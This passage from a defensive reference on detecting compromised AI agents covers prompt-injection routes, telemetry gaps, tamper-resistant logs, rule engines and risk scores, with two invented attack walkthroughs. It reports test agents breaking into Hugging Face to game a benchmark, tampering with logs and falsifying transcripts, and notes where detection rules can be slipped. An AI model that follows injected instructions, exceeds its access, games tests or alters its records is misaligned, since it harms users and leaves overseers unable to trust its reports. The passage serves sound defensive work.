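# Detecting and containing compromised AI agents: rules, risk scores and human review

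## Compromised agents and the records they leave

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step of a task and carries it out through other software. Companies use agents to repair code, answer customers and search internal documents. An agent is compromised when it acts on an attacker's instructions, or otherwise leaves its authorised task, while it still holds valid access to the systems it works on. No login fails, so the operator has to recognise the compromise from the agent's actions. Detection therefore depends first on which records exist, what each leaves out, and whether the agent could have altered them.

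### How an agent works

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu et al., 2025) divides an agent into a language model, a framework that runs tools, and a control loop that passes text between the two. The loop sends the user's request to the model with a list of available tools. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, a single request to act outside the model, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message. The framework runs the call, the loop adds the result to the model's input, and the model responds again. A session is all the tool calls an agent makes in one continuous piece of work.

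To act on another system, the agent needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that the system accepts as proof of permission. The agent often uses the account of the developer who started it. Otherwise it has a service account, which is an identity that an organisation creates for software. The credential determines what the agent can access but doesn't show why the agent is making a given request.

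The model receives the user's request, web pages and command output as a single stream of text. Current models cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from document text that reads like an instruction.

### Routes to compromise

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Zheng and colleagues staged such an attack on a software agent that they had told to download and build a project. The project's introductory file pointed to a web page containing a hidden prompt. The agent then read the machine's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server, as if this were part of the build.

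Hostile text can reach an agent through channels other than web pages. *AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents that handle files and online services, used six channels: the user's own message, an uploaded file, a web page, an add-on, memory kept from earlier work, and a connected tool service. A filter on web pages does not cover the other five.

Add-ons are a separate case because the operator installs them. Many agents accept "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts for a particular type of task. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that supervises agents from outside, lists the malicious third-party skill as a supply-chain attack, in which the harmful instructions are in place before any particular task begins.

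An attacker who steals an agent's token can send requests from another machine without using the agent. The receiving systems will record the agent's identity, but the agent's own log will have no matching entry. The theft itself can also leave a trace. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a product that flags commands that search an agent's environment for keys or passwords.

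Finally, an agent can stray from its task with no attacker involved. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for another way to get a passing score on a test that asked them to exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed on an improvised message board.

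### Why it looks like ordinary work

A compromised agent presents a valid token from its usual machine and calls the tools its operator gave it, whereas a conventional intruder often has to guess a password, log in from an unfamiliar device or bring in malicious software. A guide to incident response in SC Media, a security trade publication, points out that agents can exceed their task while staying within normal system parameters, whereas the usual detection rules flag abnormal volume or speed, or known attack patterns.

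Zhou and colleagues base their benchmark on the distinction between being able to see a resource and being authorised to use it. Permission systems do not make this distinction. For example, a developer's account can open a file of credentials, but an agent using that account to repair a test has no reason to open it.

A finished job is also weak evidence that an agent has not been compromised. Zhou and colleagues ran 328 attack cases on 20 combinations of model and agent framework, 6,560 runs in all. In 4,461 runs the agent did something unsafe, and in 4,344 of those (97%) it also delivered the work the user had asked for. For some tasks, however, the completion check required little more than a readable file. Every run contained an attack, so the results can't be used to estimate how often compromise occurs in real use.

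### Two invented cases

In case A, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent runs under the developer's account, which can read the credentials file, and the company's network lets ordinary web traffic out.

| Event | Time | What happens | Where it leaves a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10:00:00 | The developer tells the agent to fix a failing test | Agent's log |
| A2 | 10:00:08 | The agent reads the test and the code under test | Agent's log, process records |
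| A3 | 10:00:30 | It runs the test, which fails | Agent's log, process records |
| A4 | 10:00:52 | It opens a setup guide that contains a hidden instruction | Agent's log, process records |
| A5 | 10:01:10 | It reads a credentials file outside the project folder | Agent's log, process records |
| A6 | 10:01:15 | It packs the file into an archive | Agent's log, process records |
| A7 | 10:01:21 | It uploads the archive to a host it has never contacted | Agent's log, process records, network records |
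| A8 | 10:02:40 | It corrects the code, the test passes, and it reports the task as done | Agent's log, process records |

In case B, a company's support agent answers a ticket. The agent is allowed to read any customer's record because any customer may write in, and to post comments because that is how it answers.

| Event | Time | What happens | Where it leaves a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 14:00:00 | The support system assigns the agent a ticket about a late delivery | Agent's log, support system's log |
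| B2 | 14:00:03 | The agent reads the ticket, which contains a hidden instruction | Agent's log, support system's log |
| B3 | 14:00:10 to 14:01:30 | It reads 40 customer records, one call each; one belongs to the customer named in the ticket | Agent's log, customer database's log |
| B4 | 14:01:42 | It copies the 40 records into a comment that an outsider can see | Agent's log, support system's log |
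| B5 | 14:01:50 | It marks the ticket as answered | Agent's log, support system's log |

Case A contains events that would worry a security analyst even out of context, especially A5 and A7. Case B has no such events, since every call is permitted, no unfamiliar host appears, and support agents routinely read records and write comments. The harm comes from putting so many records in one comment that an outsider can read.

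### What each source of telemetry misses

Telemetry is the automatic record of what an agent, its processes and its network connections did. It comes from four sources, and anyone who has only one of them will misread at least one of the two cases.

The agent's own log contains the prompts, the model's responses and the tool calls, so it is the obvious place to find the request behind an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to capture inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes, as well as reasoning traces such as the plans that an agent rejected. SC Media's guide disagrees about reasoning traces, arguing that most production systems do not expose the model's internal reasoning, so a programme that requires it demands evidence that nobody can collect. The guide asks instead for a decision trace, which records what the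 agent had available at each step, what it selected and what came back. The decision trace is the better basis for a design because operators can record it today and it is enough for case A, where it would show the setup guide entering at A4 and the agent choosing the credentials file right after it.

An agent's log doesn't record what happens beneath a tool call. One shell command can start a script that starts further programs, and the log may hold only the first command. Sysdig, a security vendor, says the operating system registers about seven processes for each action in an agent's log. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* reports this figure from the launch of Sysdig's product but gives no method for it.

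Process records come from the operating system's kernel, the core that handles every program start, file access and network connection. A monitor there records A5 even when the agent opens the file through a script instead of a declared tool call. But the monitor has no access to the agent's task, so A6 looks exactly like a developer backing up a folder. Process records are nearly useless in case B, because the agent's program is sending requests to the support system, as it always does.

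Network records list hosts, times and volumes. They would show the new host at A7, though encryption normally hides what was sent there. They contain nothing about A5 or A6, which happen entirely on the machine, and in case B all the traffic goes to familiar addresses. Sysdig makes the same two criticisms of tools that watch only the endpoint (the machine itself) or only the network. It has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a product that combines sources, but cases A and B support it.

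Identity and cloud logs record which account requested what from which service, and whether the request was allowed. Besides the agent's own log, these are the logs that show case B, provided the database records reads as well as changes. Many administrators log only changes, to save space. Google Cloud separates this kind of detection from its process monitoring. One set of detectors examines programs and scripts in the agent's environment, while another checks identity and database logs for events such as a copy of company data leaving the organisation. Identity and cloud logs don't cover the text of the ticket or anything that happens inside the agent's machine.

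According to Google Cloud's documentation, its watcher process can take up to a minute to start, and findings arrive in "near-real time". If the watcher in case A was launched when the session began and took the full minute, it would start watching at 10:01:00, after the agent had opened the poisoned guide and ten seconds before it read the credentials. The documentation also states that the product stores nothing about events it does not classify as an incident. An operator who wants to connect a harmless-looking A4 with a later A7 would need to store those events elsewhere.

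OpenAI had alerts from two of these sources. On June 27 a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, a program trying one network port after another, inside the research environment. Responders traced it to the evaluation and to the agents' message board, but the on-call staff underestimated the finding and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The intrusion into Hugging Face began two weeks later. It was discovered on July 19 through an alert about unusual identity-related calls, which came six days after the intrusion had ended.

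### Tying events to one session and one agent

In case A, the agent's log would list a command, the process monitor would list a numbered process that opened a file, and the firewall would list a connection from a laptop. Nothing in those entries links them to each other, so a person or program has to match them up.

Zheng and colleagues link model responses to system events after the fact using three clues: which process started which, whether a system event follows a model response within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether a file name or address in the response reappears in the event. In their staged attack, this reduced 521 raw events to 37. A second language model then read the 37 and concluded that the actions did not fit the agent's stated goal. The result comes from a single test that the researchers designed themselves, though the test is very close to case A.

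These clues fail when the harmful action comes late. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromised agent that creates a scheduled job, which the operating system's scheduler runs an hour after the agent has exited. The agent's log shows only the job being set up. A system monitor records the later program and its connection to the attacker, but not the request that led to them. Combined tracing like that of Zheng and colleagues also fails, because the new program does not descend from the agent's process and starts long after the time window has closed.

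Bao and colleagues address this by labeling the agent's actions. When the agent sends a prompt to its model, their monitor assigns an identifier, which then passes to any process the agent starts and any file it writes. When the scheduler opens the file an hour later, the program it launches also receives the identifier. The method reconstructed the delayed job and a second case, in which one session planted an instruction in a file and a later session followed it. It added between 4.5% and 8% to running time on three tasks. The work shows that such tracing is possible, but both cases came from the researchers themselves, and they have not measured how often labels spread to unrelated events or get lost, so the method's reliability is still unknown.

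If all calls pass through one gateway, a simpler method is mostly enough. Wang and colleagues convert the events of four agent products into one format that gives each event its own identifier, a session identifier and the name of the tool. An analyst can then retrieve A1 to A8 as one sequence. Tracing later effects outside the agent's own processes still requires something like Bao and colleagues' labels.

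Records also need an agent identity alongside the session identifier. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for its internal store of software packages, so an entry under that credential could have come from any of them. The company removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July. Agents can also pass work to other agents, which adds another layer to trace. SC Media suggests that operators pick any agent credential in active use and check whether the system can produce the chain from the responsible human to the acting agent within two minutes.

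### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

A log is weak evidence about a compromised agent if the agent writes it or supplies its contents. OpenAI reports that models in the July incident sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs. It also reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately use. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) evaluated transcripts in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of them, always on a small scale. The two statements may concern different records, but either way a transcript alone does not prove what an agent did.

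The standard way to protect an agent's logs is to store them where new entries can be added but old ones cannot be changed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that an attacker who controls the agent could otherwise erase the evidence of the compromise. It adds that the cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards institute, lists the integrity of audit trails as an open gap and has called for logs that resist tampering by agents.

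Unalterable storage protects the entries in a log, but the log may still omit events. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, distinguishes integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the entries, from completeness, meaning that every event has an entry. Cryptographic signatures can establish integrity but cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. To detect a missing event, the auditor needs a second record from a system that the action had to pass through and that the agent does not control.

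Zhao illustrates the comparison with an invented example in which a firm claims that a person approves each attachment its agent emails to outsiders. The agent, the authorisation server that issues approvals, and the mail gateway each keep a log. For one email the three logs match, with an approval at 10:02:11, a delivery at 10:02:15, and the same recipient and digital fingerprint of the attachment. For another, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window and the gateway's log shows a delivery, but the server's log has no approval. An auditor with only the agent's log would have seen the confirmation and might well have stopped there. A third email cannot be judged, because the agent's entry lacks the identifier that would link it to the other logs and the server's log for that hour is lost.

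*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a complete log may contain the whole task, the agent's intermediate reasoning and the personal data it retrieved, which makes the log itself a target. In case B, a log that stored the full result of every call would hold its own copy of the 40 customer records. Logging which records the agent read, without their contents, would be enough to detect B3.

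Even when a record is complete and unaltered, someone still has to judge whether the agent's actions were legitimate. *AI Identity* (2026) observes that an audit trail accurately records whatever an agent does but cannot verify that the intent behind the action was legitimate. The log of B4, for example, shows a comment containing 40 records, but someone has to compare the comment with the ticket before calling it a leak.

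### Checking before an action and analysing after it

The comparison can take place before or after a tool call runs. In Wang and colleagues' system, a gateway holds a tool call while it decides whether to allow it, block it or defer it for further review. A separate analysis examines the results of completed calls while the agent carries on. The common agent frameworks offer no way to withdraw a result once a tool has returned it, so this analysis can only warn the operator or, if it finishes before the next action, tighten the scrutiny of that action.

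In case A, a check that makes A7 wait can stop the upload. From analysis after A7, the company can learn that it needs to replace its credentials, but they have already been uploaded. The upload follows A5 by 11 seconds, so an analysis of A5 that takes five seconds could still prevent it, but one that takes a minute would be too late. In case B, there are 12 seconds between the last customer record and the comment.

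Some checks belong after the action. In case A, the request to open a setup guide is unremarkable, and the hidden instruction becomes visible only in what the call returns. Checks before the action also delay the harmless calls that have to wait for them.

At either moment, the system needs a way to turn events into a decision. A rule is a fixed condition on recorded events that always gives the same result for the same events. A risk score is a number that combines several signs of compromise, and the system compares it with one or more thresholds.

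Three proportions describe how well either works. The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that the system flags. The miss rate is the share of harmful events that it fails to flag. Precision is the share of flagged events that are harmful. If a detector flags ten events and only A7 is harmful, its precision is 10%, regardless of how many thousands of harmless events it correctly left unflagged.

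## Writing rules for known signs of compromise

Operators write rules before an attack happens, so a rule covers only signs that somebody has already thought of. Some rules need only the text of one command, while others need the session's history or a record of where a piece of data came from. A rule that uses more of this information can catch more, but it takes more work to set up.

### Five kinds of rule

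| Kind | Example | Information it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden pattern | Block any shell command that uploads a file | The text of the command |
| Permitted list | Allow reads inside the project folder and the test command, and block everything else | What the task requires |
| Rate limit | Flag a session that calls one tool 20 times within a minute | A count of recent calls |
| Sequence of events | Hold an upload if the same session has already read a credentials file | The session's earlier events |
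| Data-flow rule | Customer records may not go into a comment that outsiders can read | The origin of the data and the audience of the comment |

If whoever writes a permitted list forgets something, the list blocks it, and people notice the mistake quickly because someone's work stops. Forbidden patterns let through whatever their author forgot, so a gap can go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

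Sequence rules often serve as a simpler substitute for data-flow rules. In case A, the sequence rule in the table would hold the upload at A7 because the session read a credentials file at A5, without checking whether the archive contains that file. The rule would also hold an unrelated error report if another agent uploaded it after reading a password to run a database test.

### Reducing a command to its effect

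The agent in case A could read the credentials file with a file-reading tool, a shell command, or a short script it has just written. The three calls may have little text in common, so a rule that matches text needs a version for each. In the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic notes that a rule for commands that begin with "git push", which publishes code, misses the same command when an option comes between the two words. For a firmer check, Anthropic recommends a hook, a small program that runs before each tool call and can inspect the whole command.

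ClawSentry handles the problem one step earlier. Wang and colleagues translate every event into an "effect envelope" before any rule applies. The envelope contains the capability the agent is asking for, the target, and the scope, along with the role of the file involved and the source of the evidence. For A5, all three ways of reading the file would reduce to the same entry:

| Part of the effect | Value at A5 |
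|---|---|
| Capability | Read |
| Target | Credentials file |
| Scope | One file, outside the project folder |

One rule against reading credentials outside the project then covers the file tool, the shell command and the script. The same translation helps when the agent is refused and tries again with another tool, because the capability and target stay the same even though the text of the call has changed.

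Translating an action into its effects can also fail, for example when a script hides what it will do until it runs. If ClawSentry's parser finds no evidence in such a script, ClawSentry sends it to a model reviewer, a language model that judges another agent's action, instead of blocking it automatically. Reducing actions to effects makes rules sturdier, but unclear cases still have to be decided some other way.

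### ClawSentry's fixed rules and its patterns

ClawSentry's first layer runs without a language model. Some of its fixed rules settle an event before the system calculates a risk score:

- If a high-danger tool acts on a credential or a system file, the event is critical at once.
- If the system recognises a high-danger command, the event is also critical.
- If the agent only reads an ordinary workspace file, the event is low risk, unless signs of injection or later evidence overturn that judgement.

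Other fixed rules cover three kinds of attempts to get around a restriction: an action equivalent to a capability the operator has disabled, an exact repeat of an effect the system has already denied, and generated code that would run later and traces back to a low-trust skill. Depending on the configuration, these rules keep the event under review or send it for a deeper review.

In case A, reading the test at A2 would be low risk, and so would opening the setup guide at A4 if the guide is in the workspace. A5 is less clear, because ClawSentry separates read-only tools from high-danger ones and grades shell commands by their content and effect. If a read-only tool opens a credentials file, the first rule doesn't apply because the tool isn't high-danger, and the third doesn't apply because the file isn't ordinary. ClawSentry would then score the event. An operator who wants to stop A5 every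 time should write a rule for that file that covers every tool.

Text patterns belong to ClawSentry's second layer, where they work together with a model reviewer. Wang and colleagues supply 25 of them, drawn from five categories of a list of agent risks by OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. Their published example has these parts:

| Part of the pattern | Example |
|---|---|
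| Tools it applies to | Shell and other command-running tools |
| Text to find | A call to the transfer program curl with its upload option |
| Weight | 8 |
| Exceptions | Paths for tests and for automated builds |
| Risk level | Critical |

The weight makes a strong sign count for more than a weak one when a pattern contains several expressions. Automated builds upload files all day, so reviewers would get constant false alarms without the exceptions. But each exception also exempts any attack that fits it. Case A is about a failing test, so an archive saved among the test files could fall under this exception.

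Operators can replace the whole set of patterns with their own file. The design also allows for a separate program that proposes new patterns, which an operator must approve before they take effect.

### AgentSpec and Progent: rules on tool calls

A general rule language saves an operator from building a checker for each agent. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give each rule a trigger, a set of checks and an enforcement. A rule for case A could look like this:

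```
rule @credential_read
trigger read_file
check
    is_credential_file
    !is_in_project_folder
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the agent is about to read a file, the system runs both checks, and if both hold, it asks the user whether to proceed. Each check is a small function that a programmer has to write, so the readable rule is only as good as the code behind a name like "is_credential_file". Instead of asking the user, the system can stop the agent, run a fixed replacement action, or ask the agent's own model to reconsider. Asking the model is a poor choice if the agent is compromised, because the model may still be following the attacker's text.

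Wang, Poskitt and Sun gave a coding agent risky instructions in 25 categories, with 30 in each. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In two categories, with 58 programs between them, the rules never fired, and inspection showed that the agent's code did not contain the flaw they were written to detect. In the other categories, the rules flagged 91% of the programs. The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so precision was about 83%. The rules flagged and stopped all 14 programs that would have posted sensitive files online.

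The researchers had written the rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks. The result therefore shows that the language can express rules for many known dangers, but it gives little idea of how well the rules would work against an attack nobody had described. Every instruction was risky, so the result also can't be used to estimate the false positive rate for ordinary work.

AgentSpec intervenes only when a rule applies to an action, whereas *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks a tool call unless a rule allows it. Progent's policy lists the tool calls an agent may make, including the permitted arguments. The system checks any "forbid" rules before the "allow" rules.

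In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The tasks are to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. One of those emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. By then the policy allows the agent to search and read email, look up the Slack account and post to it, but not to send email. Progent therefore blocks the forwarding and returns an error message, and the agent then posts the summary.

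Nobody could write such a list by hand for every request, so a language model drafts it from the user's instruction before the agent has read any outside material. As the agent reads more, the model proposes changes to the list. Some changes are necessary, since the agent had no information about Slack before it opened the first email. But a hostile email can also influence a proposal.

A solver, which is a program that proves or disproves logical statements, therefore compares the old and new policies. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, the system applies a new policy P′ automatically only when

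A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A policy change needs no approval if the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. Any other change must be approved by a person or permitted by a setting the operator has chosen.

Shi and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of test attacks in which the agent carries out the harmful action. They used gpt-4o, a model from 2024, both to run the agent and to write the policies. The rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against office, banking and travel agents, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. The agents completed about as many of their legitimate tasks as before.

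In these tests the system automatically approved every expansion of the policy, to imitate a careless user. The AgentDojo rate was 2.5% when the first policy was frozen for the whole session, and zero when a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few requests to read. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

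*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make errors when writing them by hand. It also warns that hostile tool results could cause the update mechanism to relax a policy. The solver shows when an update would do this, but someone still has to reject the update.

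Progent also has a weakness in case A, because it works best when a tool has separate, typed arguments, such as a recipient and a message. A shell tool takes one free-form command, so a permitted list for that command has to match text again. Unless the operator gives the agent narrower tools or reduces commands to their effects, the list is brittle in the same way as forbidden patterns.

### CaMeL: rules on data flows

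A list of permitted tools offers little protection when the attack uses a tool that the task needs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email. An injected instruction can make the agent put sensitive data into a plausible-looking email, and a rule that permits email will let it through. To catch this, the rule also has to consider where the data in the email came from.

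CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) does this by splitting the agent into parts. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the design, one language model receives only the trusted user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second model extracts values, such as a date or an address, from untrusted material but cannot call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the calls. Text in a web page therefore can't add a step to the plan.

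An attacker could still corrupt a value. If the plan contains the step "send the report to the address in the document", the attacker may change the address. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the call, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. In the example, the interpreter would refuse to send the report if the new address belonged to someone not permitted to read it.

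Accounts differ on how much CaMeL hinders agents. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the injections in AgentDojo while the agent completes a comparable share of its tasks. Shi and colleagues write that CaMeL affects how well agents do their work and requires changes to their internal structure. Both accounts are second-hand, and Shi and colleagues were presenting a competing design. However, CaMeL's design does require rebuilding the agent, which is a problem for an operator who has bought an agent and can't alter it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that it is hard to prove in advance where information will go in a Python program, because Python decides the types of values while the program runs and lets errors redirect it.

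Shi and colleagues also discuss FIDES, a system that tracks data using labels for confidentiality and trustworthiness. Someone has to label the data sources before the agent starts. This is true of data-flow rules generally, and whether they work in case B depends on that labeling.

### Running the two cases

In case A, a rule against reading credentials outside the project stops the agent at A5, before it has packed or sent anything. A permitted list confined to the project folder and the test command does the same. A pattern for uploads can't stop the agent until A7, and then only if it matches the command the agent uses. A list of permitted hosts would stop A7 whatever the command, since the agent has never contacted that host.

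The credential rule has a drawback that doesn't appear in case A. Some tests need a password to reach a database, so a developer who repairs one will trigger the rule. The operator can then give the test its own limited credential or add an exception to the rule. The limited credential takes more work but leaves the rule unchanged.

Checking for forbidden patterns would not catch case B, because the agent makes the same kinds of call as for any other ticket, but a rate limit could. By default, ClawSentry registers an anomaly when a session calls one tool at least 20 times within 60 seconds, and adds it to the session's risk score. The agent in case B reads 40 records in 80 seconds. At an even pace, it would make the twentieth call at about 14:00:49, almost a minute before it posts the comment. An operator could turn that limit into a rule that holds the next call, when the agent has read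 half the records but none has left the company. The rule would miss an agent that read slowly enough to stay below the limit.

A permitted list can also stop case B if it restricts arguments as well as tools. The support system passes the ticket's customer number to the gateway, and the rule allows the agent to read only that customer's record, so the agent breaks the rule as soon as it requests another one. But if a company writes its list for the general job of "support agent", the list will probably allow any customer number, and so permit every event from B1 to B5.

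A data-flow rule addresses the harm itself, which here is customers' records reaching someone who may not read them. Suppose that each record is labeled "readable by this customer and by support staff". Text that combines several records may go only to people who may read all of them, so only support staff may see a comment built from 40 customers' records. The rule blocks the comment at B4 because an outsider can see it. A reply that contains only the ticket customer's own record could still go to that customer.

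The rule needs both labels. If nobody has marked the records as private, the rule can't identify private data in the comment. It also can't distinguish an internal note from a public reply unless the support system sends the gateway information about who can see the comment. Even when the records are labelled, the language model returns new text with no labels attached. CaMeL avoids this problem by keeping the values in labelled variables outside the planning model. A gateway placed in front of an ordinary agent receives only the finished comment.

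Such a gateway can fall back on a sequence rule, which holds an outside comment when the session has read more than one customer's record. This rule doesn't need labels on individual values, but it still requires information about who can see the comment. It would catch case B, but it would also hold the reply to a customer whose delivery went to a neighbour who has their own account.

### What rules do well and what they cost

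Rules are fast enough to apply to every call. Wang, Poskitt and Sun found that evaluating the checks for a coding agent took 2.83 milliseconds on average, while the agent's runs took 25.4 seconds on average. A system can therefore check every call against rules and use slower methods only for cases the rules can't decide.

Rules also give repeatable results, so an operator can run a new rule over last month's sessions and see which calls it would have blocked. When a rule blocks a call, the log can record the rule and the event, and the developer can dispute either. A fixed check on a file's path returns the same result even if a hidden instruction has led the agent's model to treat reading a password as part of the job.

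This last advantage disappears if the attacker can edit the rules. Claude Code's automatic mode uses a model reviewer that takes some of its rules from settings files. Anthropic has the reviewer ignore rules in settings files inside the project folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise set its own permissions.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing the AI Agent* that rules are fast and repeatable, and produce almost no false positives when the target is a known product with a recognisable flaw. They are describing scans of installed software, where a rule can check for a vulnerable version number. An agent's behaviour is rarely as clear, because reading a credentials file can be theft in one task and routine in another. Rules also have to be maintained, and the paper's scanner has more than 1,400 of them for about 75 AI components.

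Language models can do part of the rule writing. In the AgentSpec study, OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules after being shown a tenth of the risky coding scenarios, and the rules caught 87.26% of the rest. Some rules failed because they protected only the configuration files named in the examples. In a test with a household robot, the model turned a request to prevent harmful pouring into a ban on all pouring, including watering plants. A person still has to review the rules before they take effect, because errors like these let attacks through or block legitimate work.

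Exceptions are harder to keep in order because different people add them at different times. Anthropic's documentation gives several examples. A narrow permission for a test command can allow a destructive argument that its author didn't anticipate. In the model reviewer's rules, one developer's exception can override the organisation's default block. An administrator who replaces the list of unconditional blocks removes the built-in rule against data exfiltration unless the new list includes the marker for the built-in entries. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a separate "deny" rule in centrally managed settings. The system applies this rule before consulting the model reviewer, and neither a developer nor the reviewer can override it.

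### A test in which pattern hooks barely helped

Wang and colleagues compared ClawSentry with claude-guardrails, an open-source set of hooks that check each tool call against patterns. They ran Claude Code with the MiniMax-M3 model on 60 attack cases in which a malicious skill tries to misuse the agent, and changed only the defence. Attacks succeeded in 58.33% of runs without a defence, 57.14% with the hooks and 8.62% with the full ClawSentry system. The agent also completed fewer legitimate tasks with ClawSentry.

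The difference between the hooks and no defence is smaller than one case in 60. A sample of this size can't distinguish a small benefit from none, but it would have shown a large one. The patterns failed even though the attacks had not been designed to avoid the hooks. Wang and colleagues say this is because a hook receives only one call at a time, with no information about the skill behind it or about effects the system has already denied in that session.

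This explanation applies to forbidden patterns on isolated calls. A permitted list blocks any call outside the task, whether or not it matches a known attack. Progent's results show how effective that can be, but they can't be compared with these percentages because they come from other benchmarks and another model. A data-flow rule uses the origin and audience of the data, which a pattern hook never receives. The test included neither of these alternatives. It also covered only one set of hooks on one agent, and the developers of a rival system ran it. An operator can reasonably conclude from it that a ready-made collection of command patterns is too weak to be the only defence.

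## Building a risk score from related events

Many signs of compromise are too weak to justify a blocking rule on their own. Coding agents open credentials files, pack archives and contact new hosts for legitimate reasons, so blocking every instance would stop a lot of ordinary work. A risk score lets the system respond to a combination of signs that it would allow individually.

### From events to a number

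Building a score takes five steps:

1. Link the events that belong together, usually by session, agent or account.
2. Turn each sign into a number, such as 0 for an ordinary file and 3 for a credentials file.
3. Combine the numbers, for example by adding them or by taking the largest.
4. Let old evidence expire, so that one odd event doesn't count against an agent forever.
5. Compare the result with one or more thresholds, each of which triggers a response.

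The choice in step 1 determines which signs count toward the same score. If the support system in case B opens a new session for each ticket, a score kept per session starts from zero each time. An attack spread over many tickets would then raise only a score kept for the agent's service account. In case A, the agent uses the developer's account, so a score kept per account mixes the agent's actions with the developer's. A system can keep both kinds of score if each event has a session identifier and an agent identity.

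A monitor has to link some events quickly. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a program that searches Windows computers for AI agents the company has not approved, partly by identifying the AI service each process is connected to. Many services share the same delivery network, so a connection's IP address doesn't identify the service. The program has to find the service's name in the computer's temporary list of recent DNS lookups, which keeps it for one to five minutes. After that, the program can no longer identify the service. A monitor can avoid this problem by recording the service's hostname when the process connects.

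### Risk-based alerting

Security teams were adding up weak signs of attack before they had AI agents to watch. Splunk sells software that collects an organisation's logs and searches them for evidence of attacks. Traditionally, every search that finds something raises an alert for an analyst. In *Modernize and Mature your SOC with Risk-Based Alerting*, Apger and Mills (2019) describe how narrow searches produce mostly noise, each new source of logs adds more noise, and analysts write exceptions until they become numb to the remaining alerts. Apger worked for Splunk, and Mills managed security operations at Texas Instruments.

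In risk-based alerting, a search that finds something adds a scored entry to a file on one user or machine. The analyst gets an alert only when the entries in that file meet a further condition, such as a total score above a threshold. Operators can raise an entry's score if it concerns a privileged user or a server open to the internet, and lower it if the department involved routinely runs the commands that the search found. Splunk's *Risk-Based Alerting* credits the method to a talk that Apger and Stuart McIntosh gave at the company's 2018 conference, but notes that people had already used it in other contexts. Apger (2020) also dates the early adopters to 2018.

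A Splunk guide gives example scores: 10 for traffic on an unusual port, 15 for an alert from a noisy intrusion detector, 25 for possible contact with an attacker's server, 30 for a program newly set to start with Windows, and 35 for a new scheduled task. All five on one machine would total 115. The guide also describes conditions that don't use the total. One is met when three data sources produce events about the same machine within three days. Another is met when events match several tactics within seven days. The tactics come from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, where a tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage, such as obtaining credentials or moving data out.

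Texas Instruments had about 50,000 machines and 33,000 users. According to Apger and Mills, its 80 scoring rules produced about 70,000 entries a day but only 140 alerts a month, or roughly one alert for every 15,000 entries, and 70% of the alerts were real. They also quote an engineer at Children's Mercy, a hospital group, where the share of real alerts rose from 7% in January 2019 to 19% a month later and 33% in the second quarter, while the team added 29 searches. In slides from Splunk (2019), McIntosh reports four times as many detections with no extra staff. Splunk claims a 50 to 90% reduction in alerts in its article and 30 to 80% in its guide.

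All these figures come from the seller or from customers it chose to present, and none has a comparison group. The "true positive rate" in the slides is what this reference calls precision. A team can raise precision by sending fewer alerts, and neither Texas Instruments nor the hospital reported how many attacks stayed below the threshold. The figures are reasonable evidence that scoring reduces the noise that reaches analysts, but they don't show how many attacks it catches. They also concern people's accounts and computers, not AI agents.

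Risk-based alerting searches stored logs and may cover several days. To stop the upload in case A, however, a system has to calculate a score while the call is paused.

### ClawSentry's formula

ClawSentry does this for every tool call that its fixed rules haven't settled. Wang and colleagues use six inputs:

| Input | What it rates | Range | Example of a high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Danger of the tool | 0 to 3 | A shell acting on a system resource |
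| D2 | Sensitivity of the target | 0 to 3 | A credentials file |
| D3 | Danger of the command | 0 to 3 | Deleting a folder and everything in it |
| D4 | Recent activity in the session | 0 to 2 | Ten calls to one tool within five seconds |
| D5 | Lack of trust in the agent or its workspace | 0 to 2 | An untrusted workspace |
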